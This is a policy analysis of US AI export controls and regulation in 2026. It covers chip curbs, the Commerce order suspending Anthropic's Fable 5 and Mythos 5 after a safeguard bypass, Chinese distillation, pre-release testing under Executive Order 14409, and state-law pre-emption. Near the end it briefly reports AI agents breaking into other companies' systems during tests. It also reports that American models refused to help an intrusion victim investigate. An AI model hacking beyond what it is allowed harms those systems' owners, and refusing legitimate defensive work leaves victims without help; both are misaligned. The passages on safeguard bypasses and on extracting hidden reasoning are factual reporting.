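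The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

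### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026 three bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers from both parties had pushed harder for them after reports that US intelligence believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. The reports won the bills votes, but they don't show whether withholding chips slows Chinese AI.

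- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to track their location or keep an inventory of them.
- **The Match Act** would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would have Washington apply its own controls abroad if negotiations failed to produce a match.

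Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December, but that Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues had described the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. Either way, the H200 belongs to an older generation, so its sale could still be reviewed case by case.

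As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president who wanted a sale could veto the resolution, so this would be a weak check.

The Match Act might matter most in the long run, because China needs chipmaking machines to produce any substitute for Nvidia's chips. It is also the hardest on allies. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

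Industry groups that include Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can locate its processors. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though software that depends on customers' cooperation may not catch smugglers.

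### Whether compute holds Chinese developers back

Chinese developers have said that limited access to advanced chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it admitted that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Chinese companies have reason not to want to admit such things, although a developer may like to blame a foreign government for its shortcomings. Their statements are also consistent with the licence requests for millions of American chips.

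DeepSeek's early success is weaker evidence against the controls than people often suppose. The company trained V3 under an earlier, weaker version of the controls, using H800s that Nvidia could sell legally until the October 2023 rule. A better objection is that Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite the American advantage in compute, perhaps partly through distillation. Withholding chips therefore delays a rival much less than one would expect from the gap in compute.

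How soon substitutes arrive depends on Huawei. On paper, an Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's computing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei's software also malfunctions more, especially in large clusters. The institute interprets Huawei's own plans as offering no equal to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. It estimates China's AI chip production at 1–4% of America's in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei would need both high-quality chips and large numbers of them.

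Both organisations support strict controls, and the Institute's production figures for 2026 are forecasts made in 2025. The Institute also cited an expectation that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Growth at that rate would matter if it continued for several years. According to James' August headline, Chinese chips were cornering the home market. That is compatible with low production, because local companies can hold a large share of an undersupplied market if the government keeps most imports out.

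Chinese chip production was growing before Washington approved H200 sales to China. American controls probably sped up Beijing's long-standing effort to build its own chip industry, but loosening them did not persuade Beijing to stop.

### Predictions that failed

Beijing rationed Nvidia's chips after the United States permitted their sale, whereas supporters of selling had expected the permission to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Chinese programmers do depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software, but this gives Washington little leverage when the Chinese government is willing to make them bear the burden of switching. The promised money for American taxpayers was also small, at $600 million (a quarter of $2.4 billion).

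Their warning that a ban would soon produce Chinese chips as good as Nvidia's has not come true either. In comments on the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Four years later, Huawei fills part of it with weaker chips. Nvidia also does not seem to need Chinese customers to stay ahead, since Kress said demand elsewhere was so strong that the November rule would not affect the company's total revenue.

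Supporters of withholding made mistakes too. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress noted that Beijing had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy significant volumes. Carnegie quoted the Institute's estimate of more than 2 million chips in a year if sales were unrestricted. The licence requests show that the companies wanted the chips, but the Institute had not accounted for Beijing's refusal. By December 2026, the large volumes of H200s that critics of the sales feared had not reached the mainland.

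Chinese AI also did not fall years behind after the 2022 controls, though some people expected it to. One likely reason is that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, which Washington took four years to restrict. The effect of the controls is hard to judge because China never faced the full shortage they were supposed to create. If the November rule holds up in court and officials enforce it, the next year or two will be a much better test.

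The strategy of making customers dependent on American chips has had its worst results in China, whose government is able and determined to refuse them. It is more plausible in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to protect. Yet these are two of the five countries where buyers have needed a licence since November, unless they are headquartered in the United States.

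## Export controls on models and on access to them

Chips have to be made, shipped and installed, so officials enforcing export controls can look for them and count them. A model is much harder to keep inside a country. One with a trillion 8-bit weights fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and every copy works as well as the original. Most foreign users receive only answers from the developer's servers, so there is no shipment to license. A rival can also collect enough of those answers to train its own model in some of the same skills.

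The first US export controls on AI models applied to their weights. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 added to the US control list the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A related provision covered some weights that companies trained abroad with American technology. Developers would often have needed a licence to install such a model in a foreign data centre. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the entry for weights in a later rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

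Export controls on a model's weights were the easiest kind of control to defend in law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights does not affect people who use a model through its developer's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control use instead.

### The order to Anthropic

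Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad. US citizens and permanent residents could still use them. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter.

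Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the US government and Britain's AISI had helped test the safeguards before release. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness of this size, developers could release almost nothing, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards perfect.

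Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it also reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, had tested both the safeguards that led him to restrict the model and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

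The government's best defence is that officials could not have known all this on 12 June. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the case for acting first. If a bypass might give foreigners serious cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and settle the technical argument later. That reasoning justifies a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

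On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return by exempting more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so the more dangerous version came back before the safer one. That order makes sense if officials mainly wanted to know who had access, since they can check a hundred institutions but not hundreds of millions of people.

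Commerce dropped the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to cooperate more closely with government testers.

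### What Commerce did not explain

Commerce lifted the controls without having said publicly why it had imposed them. Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions about the controls on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, which bears directly on the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic.

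The motives that reporters uncovered also do not explain why the order banned all foreigners. One worry was a weak safeguard, but the remedy for that is a better filter for users of every nationality. Semafor reported a second worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials could have addressed that by making Anthropic drop the partner.

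Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, along with everyone else. The known fix was the filter, which applies to all users. Officials most likely used nationality because export law was a quick way to make Anthropic act.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which requires one named company to get a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

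His first legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The House members pointed out that the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether the department had done either.

The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau administers. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq considers such a risk plausible, given what these models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using the section, as the bureau did, to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

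Both grounds also assume that the regulations cover models. The regulations define *technology* as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not name the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 helps people to develop, produce or use. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because the regulations exclude software that is already widely disseminated. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other possible defence, that letting people use a model through a server does not transfer the model to them. If that is right, Anthropic had not disseminated Fable 5, however many customers it had.

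### Whether using a model is an export

The main dispute is about what a foreign user receives. The government could have controlled any of three things, which Rozenshtein separates.

| What the government controls | Who needs permission | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | Anyone who sends the file abroad, and foreign staff who work with it | Little, though the control list no longer has an entry for weights |
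| **Dangerous answers**, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Officials must show which controlled item an answer helps to make or use |
| **All use of the model** | Every foreign user | The user never receives the model |

The June order fell in the last row, where the law is weakest. The bureau had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a *release*, the legal term for revealing it to someone. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or code.

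The House has also acted as though the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau that power, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

A Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then giving the laboratory access to the model is much like giving it the technology. The essay doubts this argument would work, because the regulations treat a similar case differently. With effort, an expert can reconstruct some of a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run. Yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why letting a foreigner query a model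 should be a deemed export just because the answers can be used to copy its abilities.

Commerce could instead argue that the answers themselves are the export. Instructions for attacking a power station might count as technology, and the user clearly receives them. This theory would suit a narrow order against a few kinds of answer, but Lutnick's order also covered recipes and poems. To defend it on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

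The government's policy argument is stronger than its legal one. A hostile hacker who uses Mythos 5 through a server may find the same flaws as one who has stolen the weights, so a control that covers only the weights misses much of the danger. That is a good reason for Congress to pass a new law, but it does not show that the 2018 law already covers access. The Treasury restricts some cloud services to Russia under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Harvard Law Review considers that statute an even worse basis for the June order than the 2018 law, partly because it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

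A court may never decide the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under both statutes. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the company much less to challenge.

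Even with clear legal authority, the deemed export rule would be very hard to apply to a chatbot. The rule treats a release to a foreigner in the United States as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a software company in Boston employs a Canadian engineer on a work visa, and its programming tool passes her requests to Fable 5. Each request would be an export to Canada. Anthropic sees only the company's account, not who is typing, so it would need every business customer to check its staff and block some of them. An arms manufacturer can manage such checks for a few dozen engineers, but Anthropic would need them for a large part of its customers. The National Law Review adds that some companies' systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a firm could break the rule without choosing to use a controlled model.

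The bureau's November rule on rented chips shows how officials can restrict remote use on a stronger legal basis. The rule applies to chips that have left or will leave the United States, and it treats a switch to a forbidden use as a new transfer of the hardware. WilmerHale still doubts that the bureau has authority for the whole rule. The same approach would not work for a model on a server in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights have left the country.

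The Remote Access Security Act would help more. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the act would cover foreigners who use a controlled item over a network from another location, and would let the bureau choose the items. Its sponsors intend it for chips. The bureau would still have to establish that a model is an item under its control before it could apply the act to models. In November it removed the one entry on its list that came close to covering them.

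### What American companies accuse Chinese developers of

Developers often use distillation to make a small, cheap model from a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which told the US Senate that operators tied to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Compliance Hub's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*. That averages about 1,150 conversations per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a year, so each account could have looked normal.

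In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted further efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports both accusations and notes that Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

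Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims, because the American companies hold the account records and Moonshot holds its training data. The claims could also both be true, since a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to blame copying for its rivals' progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed copying in July while asking for tighter export controls.

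There is better evidence that distillation from American models is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its article in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes researchers who used American models to write answers and code for training Chinese ones, companies that built software to automate the work, and a government that encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Much of this concerns small models for particular jobs, and it does not show that the best Chinese models owe their abilities to distillation.

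### How much ability copying transfers

A developer builds a model's basic abilities in *pretraining*, by training it on enormous amounts of text, and then improves how it handles particular tasks in *post-training*. Distilled answers help mainly with post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would therefore hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner, by slowing the updates they release between flagship models. Limits on remote computing power, he said, would hurt the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

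A rough calculation supports him. If each of the 28.8 million conversations produced 1,000 useful tokens, they would total 28.8 billion. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many. The copied text is far too little to create a frontier model from scratch, but it is plenty to teach a capable model to write code or plan a long task as Claude does. Reuters likewise reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

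This fits the Institute for Progress's rough estimate that distillation makes up for about half of China's disadvantage in compute. It also fits Kimi K3's uneven results in cyber tests, where it was weakest at building new attacks. A student model may learn the common patterns in its teacher's answers and still fail on problems where the teacher has to work out something new. Other differences between the models could also explain those results.

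*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October. Users can no longer edit the record of a conversation, a trick that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and Anthropic has separated its models from one another more strictly. If Chinese models improved more slowly after these changes, that would suggest distillation had mattered a great deal.

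Some Chinese releases are late. Zhipu planned to publish GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. But the sources blame much of the expected delay on the restriction on rented chips, which began a month after Anthropic announced its defences, so it will be difficult to separate the effects of the restriction and the defences.

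### Government responses to distillation

The US government has so far mostly issued warnings. In July Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended it as a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. In September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

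Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation and had no general policy on it. When Reuters asked about the subject on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

Diplomacy is one likely reason for the delay. DeepSeek had allegedly helped China's military and intelligence services, but before an earlier meeting between Trump and Xi, the White House decided not to put the company on the Entity List because it did not want to raise tensions (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). The two leaders were due to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen in mid-November.

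The law is another obstacle, because distillation is not illegal in itself. American courts have held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so a developer may not hold copyright in its model's answers. A case would probably have to rest on fraud, breach of contract or trade secrets, and the fraudulent accounts are the strongest evidence for such a case.

It is also unclear whether the Entity List would achieve much. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to it in January 2025, but Anthropic still accuses the company of distilling Claude. A listing restricts exports to a company, so it bars the company from using an American model only if that use counts as an export. Sanctions would avoid this problem because they can forbid services as well as goods.

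A ban on foreign access like the one in June would do little against distillation either. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the people behind the 25,000 accounts got in by hiding who they were. They could lie about their nationality too. Defences that monitor how an account behaves, or that hide the model's reasoning from every user, do not depend on users being honest about their nationality.

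## Testing before release and other domestic regulation

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their most capable AI models before release. He gave security as a reason for watching AI companies more closely, but the order disclaims any intention to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In December 2025, by contrast, Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, and his administration argued that leaving AI companies alone was necessary to compete with China.

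The orders conflict less than they appear to, because the first responds mainly to the claim about danger and the second to the claim about advantage. The June order itself reflects both claims. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration had considered a stricter rule than the order Trump signed. In early May, after previews of Mythos raised concern about hacking, officials discussed making developers get clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Officials also first wanted 90 days with each model but cut this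 to 30, which reportedly won over sceptical companies, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section describes the review:

1. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
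2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

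The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security points out that some press reports missed this. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and takes part in every step, the government tests it until 31 March, and then banks and power companies use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, so the developer might release the model to the public in May, in December or never. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner.

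The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has separate voluntary agreements with developers to test for biological and chemical risks.

The NSA is also an unusual choice of examiner because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American government ones. It therefore has its own reasons to want the best hacking model a month before everyone else. The order calls for rules on how officials may use the models they receive and leaves the details to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to design.

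Other parts of the order help defenders directly. Agencies must set up a clearinghouse with industry to check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A shortage of people to check and repair flaws slowed Project Glasswing, and these measures address that shortage, but the order itself provides no new money for repairs.

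The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios reporting relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The White House then briefed companies but did not publish the document. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who had access to it.

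### Voluntary review or licensing

Section 3 of the order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government requires developers to get permission anyway. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, bases this on what happened after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic on 12 June. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government towards general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light.

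Others had expected this. In June, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The administration has a good legal answer. The order cites no statute that would allow a licensing system, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block one without a statutory basis. A developer could decline the review and release its model without violating the order.

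But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another part of the order preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. A developer can refuse the review, but it knows that officials have already used a separate power to take a competitor's models off the market.

Both incidents happened before the framework existed. They show that officials could stop or delay a release in the summer of 2026, but not how officials have used the framework since. According to David Sacks, officials restricted Fable 5 because Anthropic had refused to fix a safeguard, not to punish it for staying out of a programme. A case in which a developer skipped the review and released a covered model anyway would reveal more, but outsiders might never learn of it. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,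 top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

GPT-5.6 went through something close to licensing. OpenAI delayed its launch at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch 12 days later. The delay was short compared with the seven-month American lead over China. But a company applying for a real licence usually knows what standard it has to meet and when to expect a decision, and it can appeal a refusal. The order gives developers none of these protections and creates no rights enforceable in court.

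In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how a company could present evidence and appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated way around a safeguard from a truly dangerous ability, the issue in dispute between the government and Anthropic in June. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power by law, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

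The largest developers may be content with an informal system. Just Security argues that voluntary review lets them share the government's authority, help write the rules and keep smaller rivals out. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. But an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations. Just Security replies that these would lock in the same advantages. This theory is hard to test because it would explain a company's support for either system. The law firm's advice is better evidence, since it shows what lawyers thought would matter when nobody knew the criteria.

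### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The government has good reasons to keep part of its test secret. If the NSA published the tasks, developers could train models on them, and high scores would mean little. Hostile governments could also learn from a detailed list of tasks which attacks worry the NSA most. And developers would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model without a promise of confidentiality.

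None of this explains why the government can't publish the rest of the framework. In September, 28 organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they agreed that some parts might have to stay confidential but asked to see the standards, requirements and structure. Such partial disclosure is possible, since Britain's AISI publishes how many machines and steps its test networks contain and how each model did, without publishing instructions for an attack. A White House official told Axios that unclassified documents are not necessarily published, which suggests that protecting secrets is at most part of the reason for withholding the framework.

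Secrecy about the framework is hardest on companies the White House has not briefed. Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that such a developer would have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. They need the information most because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be over the threshold.

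The framework is also unclear to allies. Conner asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain could lose the early access AISI needs for its tests.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. It has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangement the public would have no reliable way to find out.

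The five senators add that uncertainty could drive customers to Chinese models. Their two examples are weaker than the argument. The share price of a Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June shutdown, but one company's shares can rise for many reasons. The senators also report that during the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. That is a serious drawback of strict safeguards, but the government's secrecy is to blame only if developers made their models refuse more because they feared an unpredictable review. The letter gives no evidence of this.

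### Overriding state laws to compete with China

Several AI companies asked in 2025 for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would raise developers' costs and slow them down, which would benefit China. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

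Trump acted on this argument in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of a plan to "win[] the AI race".

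The competition argument fits some state laws much better than others. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so it affects the companies said to be in the race. But many state laws concern discrimination in hiring, surveillance at work, deepfakes or privacy. Connecticut's requirement that employers tell applicants about their hiring software, for example, does not slow the training of frontier models. The administration's December order said federal legislation should not override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own purchase and use of AI.

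States object first that the president has no power to block their AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" and that Florida would keep regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates at the expense of people whom state laws protect. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) confirms that only Congress can pre-empt a state law. The Justice Department has to ask a court to strike one down, for instance by arguing that it unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

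They also answer that Washington offers nothing in exchange. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to an earlier proposal had been "you can't preempt something with nothing." In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip that proposal from the budget bill, and supporters of pre-emption later failed to attach it to the defence policy law.

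The litigation has produced no major ruling, but it may have influenced Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits can't be the whole reason, because Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after objections from business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

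In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

The November 2026 elections made a sweeping override of state AI laws less likely, because Democrats will control the House from January. The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft by the same two members. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

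On 19 November Trahan proposed a much weaker form of pre-emption, in which federal law would set only a minimum. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New Jersey then passed a law allowing only three. The existing bill would block New Jersey's law, but Trahan's version would let it stand because it is more protective. Developers would then lose most of the uniformity they wanted, since a company that operates nationwide would have to meet the strictest state's deadline. Courts would also have to decide which of two rules is more protective, which is harder when the rules differ in more than one way.

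### The White House Accord

The White House relied on promises from AI developers while Congress argued about rules for them. On 29 September 2026, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order issued the same day that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The one-page accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

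The signatories promised to work with independent auditors and keep their systems from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. This responded more to recent accidents than to a foreign threat, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force. He has repeatedly dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax.

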